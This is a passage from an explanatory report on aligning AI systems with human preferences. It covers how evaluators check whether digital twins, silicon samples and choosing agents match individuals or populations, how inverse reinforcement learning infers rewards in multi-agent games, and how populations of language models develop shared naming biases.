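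The argument is much stronger when a response affects people other than the user. If a user wants help harassing a neighbour, the chatbot cannot satisfy both people, however accurately it predicts what each wants. In such cases, developers must combine people's preferences or apply a principle that overrides some of them. They also have to decide which behaviour users may change, and that decision applies to everyone.

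Developers need to combine preferences, but they don't have to pool the comparisons before estimating what individuals want. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, separate two problems that a pooled reward model solves together: predicting how people would judge responses they have not seen, and deciding what to do when their judgements conflict. Park and colleagues show how to estimate individual rewards first and then combine them by an explicit rule. Developers could then compare a policy that maximises average reward with one that protects the worst-off group, and see who gains and loses under each. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) adds that every method of training on preferences amounts to a rule for collective decisions, whether or not its designers chose it as one.

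An explicit voting rule makes that choice visible but does not make the result democratic. Dai and Fleisig point out that voters in a standard election model rank a fixed list of candidates, whereas annotators compare a small sample from an endless range of possible responses. Annotators may also differ from the people who will use the system, so even a perfect rule for combining their preferences would only reveal what suits the annotators.

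Even a fully personalised chatbot would need some information about the population, because a new user has not yet made any comparisons. With partial pooling, developers would still have to choose which population's average to start from, and people with unusual preferences would wait longest for responses that suited them.

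## Checking whether an AI agent matches human preferences

Developers who personalise an AI system need to check whether it chooses as its users would. Social scientists who use language models in place of survey respondents need a similar check. Either group may report that a system "matches human preferences", but the phrase can mean four different things.

- An average match means that the system's average answer equals people's average answer.
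- A distribution match means that the system gives each answer to a question as often as people do.
- A joint match means that combinations of answers to different questions are as common in the system's output as they are among people.
- An individual match means that the system gives the same answers as a particular person.

*Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) draws similar distinctions and warns that success on one kind of match does not imply success on another.

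### How one match can hold without the next

Suppose half of a population rates a policy 1 out of 5 and the other half rates it 5. A system that always answers 3 matches the population's average but no individual's rating.

Suppose everyone gives a second policy the same rating as the first. A system that picks 1 or 5 at random for each policy matches the real distribution of ratings for both. But half of its simulated respondents like one policy and dislike the other, which no real person does.

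A system could match the population's joint distribution of answers perfectly by copying every person's full set of answers and shuffling the names. Its answers for a given person would still be right only half the time.

A perfect individual match guarantees the other three, but an imperfect one does not. Suppose 60 percent of people choose A and 40 percent choose B. An agent that picks A at random 60 percent of the time has the right distribution. It agrees with a randomly chosen person 52 percent of the time, because the chance that both pick A is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and the chance that both pick B is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. An agent that always picks A agrees with people 60 percent of the time, even though its distribution is badly wrong.

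If an agent picks A with the same probability *q* for everyone, it agrees with people's choices at a rate of 0.6*q* + 0.4(1 − *q*), or 0.4 + 0.2*q*. This can't exceed 60 percent, so only an agent that uses information about the person can do better. How much better depends on how consistent people are, as the three populations from the start of this report show.

| Population | People who repeat their own answer | Best possible personalised agent |
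|---|---|---|
| Fixed tastes | 100% | 100% |
| Identical waverers | 52% | 60% |
| Mixture with coin-tossers | 70% | 70% |

Researchers often divide an agent's accuracy by the rate at which people repeat their own answers, called retest accuracy. Among the identical waverers, an agent that always picks A scores 60/52, or 115 percent, even though it uses no information about individuals. A fair evaluation therefore also reports the score from giving everyone the most common answer.

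An early test, run by Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues in 2024, had a similar weakness. It was a Turing test of chatbots' behaviour that compared their moves in economic games with those of tens of thousands of people, checking whether a chatbot's move was at least as typical of people as a randomly chosen person's move. In the 60/40 population, an agent that always picks A would never fail this test.

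### Digital twins of survey respondents

A digital twin is a language model that receives information about one person, such as an interview or survey answers, and answers new questions as that person would. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes twins built of 1,052 American adults. Each person talked with an AI interviewer for about two hours and completed surveys, economic games for real money and five published experiments.

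The best-known result from the original version was a score of 85 percent. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that this means the twins were 85 percent as accurate as the participants were at repeating their own answers two weeks later, not that the twins gave the right answer 85 percent of the time.

Park and colleagues revised the study in 2026 with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. They tested the model on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, an American survey of attitudes and circumstances, and withheld each person's answers.

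| Source of the answers | Correct answers | Divided by retest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Twin with demographics only | 60.4% | 76% |
| Twin with interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Twin with interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Giving everyone the most common answer scores 75 percent on the adjusted scale, and twins given only demographics score barely higher. Twins given both the interview and the survey answers close two thirds of the gap between that 75 percent and people's own consistency. This is good evidence of an individual match on survey questions, although Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews contained direct answers to about one question in ten.

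The match was weaker for the sample as a whole. The spread of answers from the best-informed twins was 87 percent of the spread among people, compared with 70 percent for twins given only demographics. The twins' attitudes were also too strongly correlated with each other. The average strength of the correlation between two questions was 0.21 for the best-informed twins and 0.12 for people.

Personal information did not make the twins more accurate in the economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.29 for twins with interviews and surveys, 0.27 for twins with demographics only, and 0.28 for predicting the average choice. People differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. A smaller model trained on other participants' choices reduced the error to 0.24, but it predicted the same choice for nearly everyone, much like the agent that always picks A. The games were the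 study's most direct test of preferences, since participants' choices affected how much money they received. Success at predicting survey answers is therefore weak evidence that a twin can choose for someone.

A large study of other twins was less encouraging, even for survey answers. It used the public dataset from *Twin-2K-500* (2025), which contains more than 2,000 Americans' answers to over 500 questions each. In a first test, twins built from these answers reached 72 percent accuracy on held-out questions, which is 88 percent of people's accuracy in matching their own earlier answers. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) then invited people from the dataset to take part in 19 new studies and compared 1,784 people with their twins on 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article.

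| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average error divided by the scale's range, so a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.833. The scores are not adjusted for how consistently people answer. Hundreds of personal answers barely improved accuracy over demographics alone, though they did improve the correlation.

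Peng and colleagues explain how the two measures can diverge. Suppose two people with similar demographics rate their feeling of lacking control as 2 and 4. Twins given only demographics might answer 3 for both, while twins given full information might answer 3 and 5. Every answer is one point off, so accuracy is the same, but only the fully informed twins show which person feels less in control. A company could use such twins to rank customers by interest, but not to learn what each customer will pay.

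The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Their average answers also differed from people's by about a third of a standard deviation, which Peng and colleagues compare to the error from asking only ten or so people.

The two studies' results probably differ mainly because their test questions were of different kinds. Some of Park and colleagues' twins were given a person's other answers to the survey that the test questions came from, whereas Peng and colleagues tested theirs on entirely new studies. A better model might also help, but Peng and colleagues tried several, including Gemini 3 Pro, and the highest correlation was 0.23.

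Other research also finds that digital twins can resemble a type of person more than the individuals they model. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that models with low average error in predicting personality scores often made predictions close to what is typical of the population. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites an analysis in which a few facts about a person predicted the twin's answers better than they predicted the person's own.

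### Agents that choose for users

A person's past choices may be more useful to an agent than an interview. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) asked 267 Americans to choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. The participants then chose between 13 similar pairs, and Claude Opus 4.5 tried to predict those choices.

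The agent correctly predicted 65 percent of the choices with no information about the person, 71 percent with the written instructions, and 74 percent with the earlier choices. A standard economic model of risk, fitted to each person's earlier choices, predicted 75 percent. Two earlier choices were enough to be as useful as the written instructions.

This experiment directly tests whether the agent matches individuals, because the agent had to predict new choices by particular people. Personal data improved its predictions by up to 9 percentage points. The overall score depends partly on how hard the questions were. Given people's earlier choices, the agent correctly predicted 99 percent of the choices on two easy questions, but only about 70 percent on the other eleven. The second set of questions differed slightly from the first, so the experiment can't show how many of the agent's errors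 came from people's own inconsistency.

The averages also hide differences between people. Past choices worked better than written instructions for 46 percent of participants, and worse for 28 percent. Participants had to say which the agent should use, and among those for whom one worked better, 56 percent picked it. This was not significantly better than chance, so users may not be able to tell which agent represents them well.

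Personalisation can also narrow a person's choices. *The Basic B**** Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4o make 50 choices for each of 1,000 Facebook users. Every choice was between two pages the user already followed, so neither option was wrong, and the study measured how varied the choices were, not whether they matched the user's.

A generic agent favoured popular pages compared with random picks from the same pairs. A personalised agent favoured them less, but its choices covered a narrower range of topics than the generic agent's. These effects were small, at most about a third of a standard deviation.

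In a second experiment, 348 people chose films, books or podcasts, and agents then chose from the same lists. The generic agent's choices were about two standard deviations more popular than people's own. The personalised agent's choices were less popular than people's own, so it made people's tastes look more unusual than they were.

*LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025) found a similar loss of variety among simulated shoppers. The agents closely matched people on whether to buy something, with a score of 0.9 out of 1, but chose different products. Duplicates made up 45 percent of the agents' selections, compared with 23 percent of people's.

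Agents can also increase the variety of outcomes. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) describes an experiment in which people wrote instructions for agents that negotiated for them. The outcomes varied more than when people negotiated directly, perhaps because people wrote their instructions differently. More variety does not necessarily mean a better match to human preferences, because the distribution of outcomes can be too wide as well as too narrow.

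More personal information can make an agent's choices worse. In an example from *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026), an agent with no information about the user finds a $91 economy ticket. When it can read the user's emails, it infers from three messages about finance that the user would pay more and recommends a $601 business-class ticket. The agent may be right that the user can afford the ticket, but that doesn't mean the user wants to spend the money.

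### Matching the answers but not the respondents

In silicon sampling, researchers give a language model demographic details, such as age and sex, and have it answer a survey as someone who fits them. The simulated respondents do not represent particular people, so researchers can test the joint match but not an individual match.

In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) tested six language models on 100 questions from each of two surveys of Americans. They treated each person's full set of answers as a point and measured its distance to the nearest simulated respondent. They then took the distance within which 95 percent of people had a simulated counterpart and divided it by the same measure calculated between people. A ratio of 1 means the simulation represents people as well as another human sample would, and a higher ratio means it leaves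 some people without a close counterpart.

| Source of the simulated respondents | World Values Survey | American National Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
| Each answer drawn separately | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.04 | 1.09 |

The second row comes from a program that draws each answer independently, using the percentages in the human data. It ignores any connection between a person's answers, yet it did better than every language model in the main test. A Gaussian copula is a statistical model that reproduces both these percentages and the strength of the correlation between answers to each pair of questions.

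This comparison favours the two statistical methods, because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted them to the same people they used for the test. The main test also used mostly small or inexpensive language models, so it doesn't fully represent the best ones. Stronger models and longer reasoning brought some results close to or below those of the independent draws, but none did better than the copula.

Correcting the language models' percentages on each question reduced their ratios to between 1.13 and 1.15 on the first survey. That was slightly better than independent draws but still worse than the copula, so the wrong percentages explain only part of the failure. Some models, such as Llama 3.3 70B, produced respondents who clustered around typical sets of answers and left unusual people unrepresented.

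*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) argues that researchers should always compare simulated samples with a copula. If a language model can't outperform the copula, the model adds nothing beyond the correlations already in the human data. But a copula needs human answers to the same questions, so it can't replace a language model when nobody has asked them yet.

Training can help simulated respondents match the combinations of answers that real people give. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) trained separate components to estimate how common each answer is and which answers occur together. This improved the combinations without making single answers less accurate, but the simulated respondents still didn't match as well as a fresh sample of real ones.

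### Centaur and the difference between predicting and generating

Researchers have also tried to simulate participants in psychology experiments. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025) describes Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on more than 10 million choices that over 60,000 people made in 160 experiments. *Centaur* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the model predicted new participants' choices better than specialised psychological models did in almost every experiment.

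These predictions use the choices a participant has already made, which can make prediction much easier. Suppose someone repeats their last choice nine times out of ten. A model that always predicts a repeat will be right 90 percent of the time, but if it has to generate a series of choices itself, it will make the same choice every time.

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, tested both abilities on three tasks. In one, an option gives a reward 80 percent of the time and another 20 percent, and the odds swap after 50 trials. Centaur predicted choices in this task better than Llama, the general-purpose model it was built from. But when Centaur generated its own choices, some simulated participants never switched to the better option. The choices it had to predict came from a simple learning model rather than people, so this test is less direct than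 the other two.

The second task, with data from 31 people, measures exploration. People try a less promising option more often when they have six choices left than when they have one, because they have more chances to use what they learn. Centaur predicted people's choices about as well as a specialised model did, but when it made its own choices, it did not explore more with six left than with one. In the third task, which was not part of Centaur's training, participants sort cards by a rule that changes without warning. Centaur made many more errors than people did.

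*Centaur* had reported that the model's behaviour on the exploration task matched the whole range of human behaviour, not just the average. The findings conflict, perhaps because the developers compared the rewards earned and an estimate of how much participants valued new information, while Namazova and colleagues compared how often participants chose the better option.

On a different task, *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) notes that Centaur reproduced the variety of human strategies, from planning ahead to repeating choices that had been rewarded before. So a model can match the human distribution on one measure and fail on another. These studies mostly compare Centaur with other models, so they don't show how close its predictions come to people's own consistency.

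*Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur would not be a theory of the mind even if its predictions were accurate, because it does not specify the mental processes that produce behaviour. This matters less to someone who wants a forecast, provided the model has passed tests in similar situations. Centaur also did not solve the problems with digital twins, since the twins that Peng and colleagues built from it performed worse than twins built from a GPT model.

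### When matching the distribution is enough

A pollster who wants to know how many people will choose A needs an agent that matches the population's overall split, not each person's choice. In the 60/40 population, the agent that picks A at random 60 percent of the time gives the right forecast. The agent that always picks A agrees with more people but predicts that everyone will choose A.

Some evidence suggests that language models can make such forecasts. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) cites a study of 57 consumer surveys in which simulated answers achieved about 90 percent of the attainable correlation with the human results. A company could use a simulation like this to decide which product ideas to test on people. Even when the correlation is high, the forecast percentages can be wrong, because a simulation can rank products correctly while overstating demand for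 all of them.

Simulated experiments have a similar limitation. Across the five experiments in Park and colleagues' study, effect sizes among the twins correlated at 0.92 with those among people, but were typically 4.9 times too large. The number of participants an experiment needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so a researcher who relied on a simulation with this error would recruit about 1/24 of the people needed. Five experiments are also too few to show that the correlation would hold in general.

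Simulating more respondents doesn't remove this kind of error either, because a million simulated answers can give a very precise estimate of the wrong average. A safer approach is to survey some real people and use twins of many others to adjust the result. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) examines whether twins contain enough information about individuals for this to work.

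If the twins' answers correlate at *r* with people's, a standard adjustment can reduce the number of people needed to 1 − *r*² of the original number. With the correlation of 0.20 that Peng and colleagues found, a survey of 1,000 people would still need 960. A correlation of 0.7 would reduce this to 510. Even a survey that reports only totals can therefore benefit from twins that match individuals more closely.

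### What a sound check needs

To claim that an agent matches individual people's preferences, an evaluator needs repeated choices from identifiable people. Otherwise, the evaluator can't separate the agent's mistakes from people's own inconsistency. The questions should involve the kind of choice the agent will make. For example, an agent that will spend someone's money should be tested on spending choices, not just on survey questions about values.

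The evaluator must also withhold some questions from the agent, including some unlike any it has seen. Familiar experiments are a poor test because their results may be in the model's training data. Peng and colleagues found that a default option strongly influenced their digital twins in a classic experiment but not in a new one.

To check whether agents have learned about individuals, an evaluator can swap them between people with similar demographics and measure accuracy again. If accuracy hardly falls, the agents describe groups rather than individuals. For example, if 60 percent of the population's choices are A, agents that always pick A will score 60 percent before and after any swap.

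To check whether agents combine answers the way people do, the evaluator can compare how often each combination occurs in the agents' output and in a human sample. Comparing that sample with a second human sample shows how much difference to expect by chance. This check matters even when the agent serves individuals, because a person's choices may depend on one another. An AI travel agent that correctly predicts 60 percent of a user's flights and 60 percent of their hotels might still repeatedly book hotels in the wrong city.

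Finally, the evaluator should report errors for each person as well as on average. An average accuracy of 75 percent could mean that the agent is right three quarters of the time for everyone, or that it is always right for three quarters of people and always wrong for the rest. To tell these apart, the evaluator needs enough choices from each person. If an agent is right 75 percent of the time, its score on 20 held-out choices has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Reducing this to 5 points takes 75 choices, more than most of these studies collect from anyone on a single kind of decision.

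## Learning preferences from agents that react to one another

In most of the examples so far, one person's best choice did not depend on what others chose. But shopkeepers, drivers and AI agents often have to anticipate one another, so a group's behaviour reflects both what its members want and how their choices interact. An observer with a complete record of what each individual did can therefore still misread their preferences.

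### Two shops on a Sunday

Suppose two rival shopkeepers each decide whether to open on Sundays. A shopkeeper who opens gives up a day off but attracts customers, especially if the other shop is closed. The table shows how much each outcome is worth to the shopkeeper who is choosing.

| | Other shop closed | Other shop open |
|---|---|---|
| Stay closed | 3 | 0 |
| Open | 4 | 1 |

Opening is worth 1 more than staying closed, whatever the other shopkeeper does, so both open and each gets 1. Both would prefer that neither opened, because each would then get 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

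An observer who treats the two shopkeepers as one chooser would infer that the pair prefers having both shops open, since it could close them and never does. The observer would then predict that the shopkeepers would oppose a ban on Sunday trading, although both would vote for one. Their preferences are identical and stable, so watching more shopkeepers or more Sundays would not correct the mistake. Their behaviour shows only that each prefers opening to staying closed when the other shop is open.

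### Mild preferences, divided streets

Interaction can also make moderate preferences look extreme. In *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971), the economist Thomas Schelling placed members of two groups on a line or a board and let them move if too few of their neighbours belonged to their own group.

A small version has twelve houses around a lake, with six A families and six B families. Each family looks at its four nearest neighbours, two on each side, and is content if at least two belong to its own group. At each step, a randomly chosen discontented A family swaps houses with a randomly chosen discontented B family.

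| Step | Houses 1 to 12 | Discontented families | Average share of neighbours from own group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A A B B A B A B A B A B | 2, 3, 5, 12 | 42% |
| 2 and 12 swap | A B B B A B A B A B A A | 5, 10 | 50% |
| 5 and 10 swap | A B B B B B A B A A A A | 7, 8 | 67% |
| 7 and 8 swap | A B B B B B B A A A A A | None | 75% |

The groups end up completely separate, and four families have no near neighbours from the other group. No family needs more than half of its neighbours to be like it, but an observer might infer that families want three quarters. If houses 2 and 3 had swapped first, A and B families would have alternated all the way round, and everyone would have been content. The same preferences can therefore produce a mixed street or a divided one.

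We can learn more about the families' preferences from their moves than from the final map. Families moved only when they had just one neighbour from their own group.

### Inferring rewards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is a systematic way to infer preferences from behaviour. It starts with records of behaviour and looks for a reward, which gives a number to each action in each situation, that would make this behaviour the best available. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward and looks for the policy, or rule for acting, that yields the most reward.

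Many different rewards usually fit the same behaviour. Doubling all the rewards never changes which behaviour is best, and if every action has the same reward, any behaviour is optimal. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (Alkır, Saldı and colleagues, 2026) uses a common remedy, the principle of maximum causal entropy. The analyst picks some features of behaviour, such as how often people buy each product, then chooses the most random policy that reproduces their observed averages, because it adds the fewest assumptions. For a single choice, this leads to the logit formula. The method gives one explanation of the behaviour, but it doesn't show that people really have those rewards.

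In a game, the analyst must also make an assumption about how players respond to one another. The usual assumption is that they are in a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could do better by changing only their own policy. For the two shops, both opening is an equilibrium whether a Sunday with both closed is worth 3, 0 or 100 to each shopkeeper, so the analyst can't tell from their behaviour which of these values is correct.

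### Population-level and individual-level methods

With thousands of agents, modeling how each one responds to every other is impractical. A mean-field game replaces the other agents with their distribution, such as the share of taxis in each district. This distribution is called the mean field. Each agent responds to it but is too small to change it. In equilibrium, everyone's policy is the best response to the mean field, and everyone following that policy produces that mean field.

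In a hypothetical town with thousands of shops, a share *m* of them open on Sundays. A shopkeeper gets 3 − 3*m* by staying closed and 1 more by opening, so everyone opens and gets 1. The average shopkeeper gets 3 − 2*m*, which is highest when nobody opens. Theorists call the outcome with the highest average reward the social optimum.

In 2018, Yang and colleagues proposed inferring rewards by treating the population as a single decision maker. Its state is the mean field, its action is the policy that everyone follows, and its reward is the population's average. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Individual-Level Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games*, call this population-level inference. They show that it is valid in general only if agents are fully cooperative, meaning each tries to maximise the population's average reward. A single decision maker would choose the social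 optimum, so the method infers rewards under which the observed behaviour is socially optimal. These estimates are biased if agents pursue their own rewards instead.

Chen and colleagues' alternative estimates the mean field from individual records and then holds it fixed. Let *J*(*μ*, *π*) be the total reward an agent expects from policy *π* in mean field *μ*, and let *μ*₀ and *π*₀ be the observed ones. Each method looks for a reward that makes one of these differences as large as possible:

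population level: *J*(*μ*₀, *π*₀) − max *J*(*μ*, *π*), where *μ* results from everyone following *π*

individual level: *J*(*μ*₀, *π*₀) − max *J*(*μ*₀, *π*)

The largest possible value is zero in both cases. At the population level, this means no policy would be better if everyone adopted it. At the individual level, it means no agent could do better if it alone changed policy.

Suppose an analyst knows that a shopkeeper gains *u* by opening and loses *v* times *m* because of the other shops, but doesn't know that *u* is 1 and *v* is 3. Using the population-level method, the analyst would see that everyone opens and conclude that *u* is at least as large as *v*, which is false. Using the individual-level method, the analyst would conclude only that *u* is not negative. This is correct, but it doesn't restrict *v*, because no shopkeeper can change *m*. The individual-level method therefore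 avoids the bias but can't show whether a ban would make the shopkeepers better off. The town is also a counterexample to a remark by Chen and colleagues that a unique equilibrium is socially optimal.

Chen and colleagues tested both methods on five simulated games with 100 agents each. They used each method to learn a reward from the agents' behaviour, then changed how the game worked and calculated the socially optimal policy under the learned reward. The table shows how far this policy was from the one under the true reward, so lower is better.

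| Game | Observed behaviour | Individual-level method | Population-level method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment in quality | Equilibrium | 0.31 | 1.13 |
| Malware spread | Equilibrium | 0.41 | 1.47 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | Equilibrium | 7.09 | 7.55 |
| Virus infection | Social optimum | 1.54 | 1.89 |
| Left or right | Social optimum | 0.68 | 0.73 |

The individual-level method did much better in the first two games, but its advantage in rock-paper-scissors was no larger than the variation between runs. It also needed less data, since one play of a game produces 100 individual records but only one record of the population.

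It is unclear how the individual-level method came so close to the true social optimum in the investment example. In each round, a firm earns 0.03 for each point of its own product quality, loses 0.2 for each point of the average firm's quality, and pays 0.2 if it invests. A firm with the lowest quality typically recovers the cost of investing in about four rounds, but firms would do better on average if none invested. Like the shopkeepers, they would behave the same way if the harm from other firms were zero, although the social optimum would then be different. The data therefore contain no information about that harm.

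### Altruism, hidden types and other extensions

Agents may be partly selfish and partly cooperative. Suppose shopkeepers give the harm they do to others a weight of *λ*, from 0 for no concern to 1 for full concern. They open if 1 is greater than 3*λ*, so every shop opens if *λ* is below one third. In effect, the population-level method assumes that *λ* is 1, and the individual-level method assumes that it is 0. *Inverse Learning of the Altruism and Cost Level* (2026) instead infers altruism along with agents' costs. Sunday openings alone could not reveal both, because every shop would also open if *λ* were 0.9 and *v* were 1 instead of 3.

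*Inverse reinforcement learning for indefinite mean-field social optimization with multiplicative noise* (2026) addresses the fully cooperative case and describes it as unexplored, although the 2018 method already covered it.

Alkır and colleagues apply maximum causal entropy to agents who care about their long-run average reward. They tested their method on simulations of malware spread and consumer choice. For consumer choice, they used a flexible class of reward functions that *Kernel Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games* (2025) had applied to agents who discount future rewards. The recovered policies closely matched the simulated agents' behaviour, but this is weak evidence that the method found the right rewards, since different rewards can produce the same policy. The theory assumes that the analyst knows the true mean field and feature averages,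 which in practice must be estimated from limited data.

These methods assume that all agents have the same reward. *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) allows for hidden types, such as taxi drivers who prefer long or short trips. Its method estimates the type behind each record and learns how the reward depends on type. In simulations with mixed types, its policies were close to the true ones, while the population-level method did worst. However, it gives each type its own mean field, so it models drivers who prefer long trips as if they competed only with one another.

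They also applied the method to a month of taxi records from part of Queens, New York, assuming two types of driver. In one version, they estimated that new prices would raise drivers' average profit by 2.8 percent and reduce the number of passengers by 0.4 percent. They appear to have calculated these profits with a function the method had learned, so the result is not independent evidence that the method identified drivers' preferences.

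### Learning from comparisons of whole games

Asking people to compare outcomes can reveal preferences that their behaviour does not. A shopkeeper can compare a Sunday when every shop is closed, worth 3, with one when every shop is open, worth 1. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the shopkeeper would choose the closed Sunday 88 percent of the time. From these answers, the analyst would learn that *v* is larger than *u*, which no record of Sunday openings could show.

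*Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies how to train several agents on preference comparisons. Each comparison records which of two complete plays of a game each player prefers. The aim is to find a Nash equilibrium from a fixed dataset.

With a single agent, it is enough for the data to cover the best policy. Zhang and colleagues prove that with several agents, covering the equilibrium is not enough, but it is sufficient to also cover every case in which only one player departs from it. In the example with two shops, the data need to include Sundays when both open and Sundays when only one does. Otherwise, the learner cannot tell whether a shopkeeper would gain by closing. With ten players who each choose once among three actions, this means covering 21 of the 59,049 combinations of actions.

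*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026), which deals with unreliable feedback, distinguishes two kinds of data coverage. The data must show how the game moves from one situation to the next, and the plays that people compare must differ in ways that reveal the rewards.

Data that are enough to find an equilibrium may not show what people would like best. The equilibrium test can leave out the case where both shops are closed, which is the two shopkeepers' favourite shared outcome. A developer who wants agents to serve people's shared preferences therefore needs comparisons that include such outcomes, and has to train the agents to reach the best one rather than an equilibrium.

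Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of different datasets in Overcooked, a video game in which two agents prepare food together. Each dataset contained 960 plays.

| Plays in the dataset | Average score after training |
|---|---|
| All by two experts | 3 |
| Three quarters by experts, one quarter random | 35 |
| Half by experts, one quarter by an expert and a novice, one quarter random | 222 |
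| Equal parts experts, expert with novice, two novices, and random | 239 |

Replacing a quarter of the dataset with plays by an expert and a novice raised the score from 35 to 222. This supports the theory, but plays in which one agent was a novice did not clearly help in three other games. In one of them, a game of tag, expert play mattered more than variety. Zhang and colleagues simulated the preferences from the games' true scores, so the experiments do not test how well people can compare long interactions between several agents.

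### Language models that develop a shared bias

Groups of AI agents can also develop a preference that their members do not show when tested alone. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had language models play a naming game. In the main two-name experiment, each group had 24 copies of the same model. At each step, two random agents each chose the name Q or M. Each gained 100 points if their choices matched and lost 50 if they did not. An agent could see its last five rounds but did not know that it belonged to a group.

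The rules favour neither name. The researchers first measured which name an agent chose when its memory was empty, then ran 40 groups per model until each group agreed on a name.

| Model | Agents that chose M with an empty memory | Groups that settled on M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 |

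None of the models had a statistically significant preference at the start, but three showed a strong collective bias towards M. Claude's 26 to 14 split is weak evidence of a collective bias, since a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 8 percent of the time. The choice of names also mattered, as groups of Llama 3 agents always settled on X over Y but chose F over J only 24 times out of 40.

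The bias came from how agents reacted to their experience. Llama 3.1 agents usually kept a name that had matched and switched after a mismatch, but they did not treat the names equally. After playing M against Q and then Q against M, an agent chose M 85 percent of the time. With the names swapped, it chose Q only 45 percent of the time. By the third round, the overall probability of choosing M was 56 percent. More agents then matched on M, which made them more likely to choose it again.

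An evaluator who tested each agent once with an empty memory would have found no bias. Individual agents were biased, but only after certain histories. A memory of five rounds with two names allows 1,024 histories, and the group's behaviour determines which ones are common. A partial test can even indicate the wrong name. In the second round, Llama 3.1 agents chose M slightly less than half the time, yet every group settled on it.

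Ashery and colleagues conclude that developers should test alignment in groups as well as in individuals. An evaluator could run many groups, record their histories, swap the names in those histories, and give them to single agents. If an agent's choices do not swap too, the evaluator has found a source of the bias.

Group tests can also show how easily a few agents change everyone else's behaviour. In groups of 48 Llama 3 agents that had settled on Q, a single agent that always chose M was enough to switch the others to M. Switching a group from M to Q took six agents that always chose Q. Testing the other agents separately with an empty memory would not reveal this vulnerability.

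The experiments used older models and arbitrary names, so they do not show how often current agents develop shared biases about things that matter. Each group also consisted of copies of one model, and mixed groups may behave differently.
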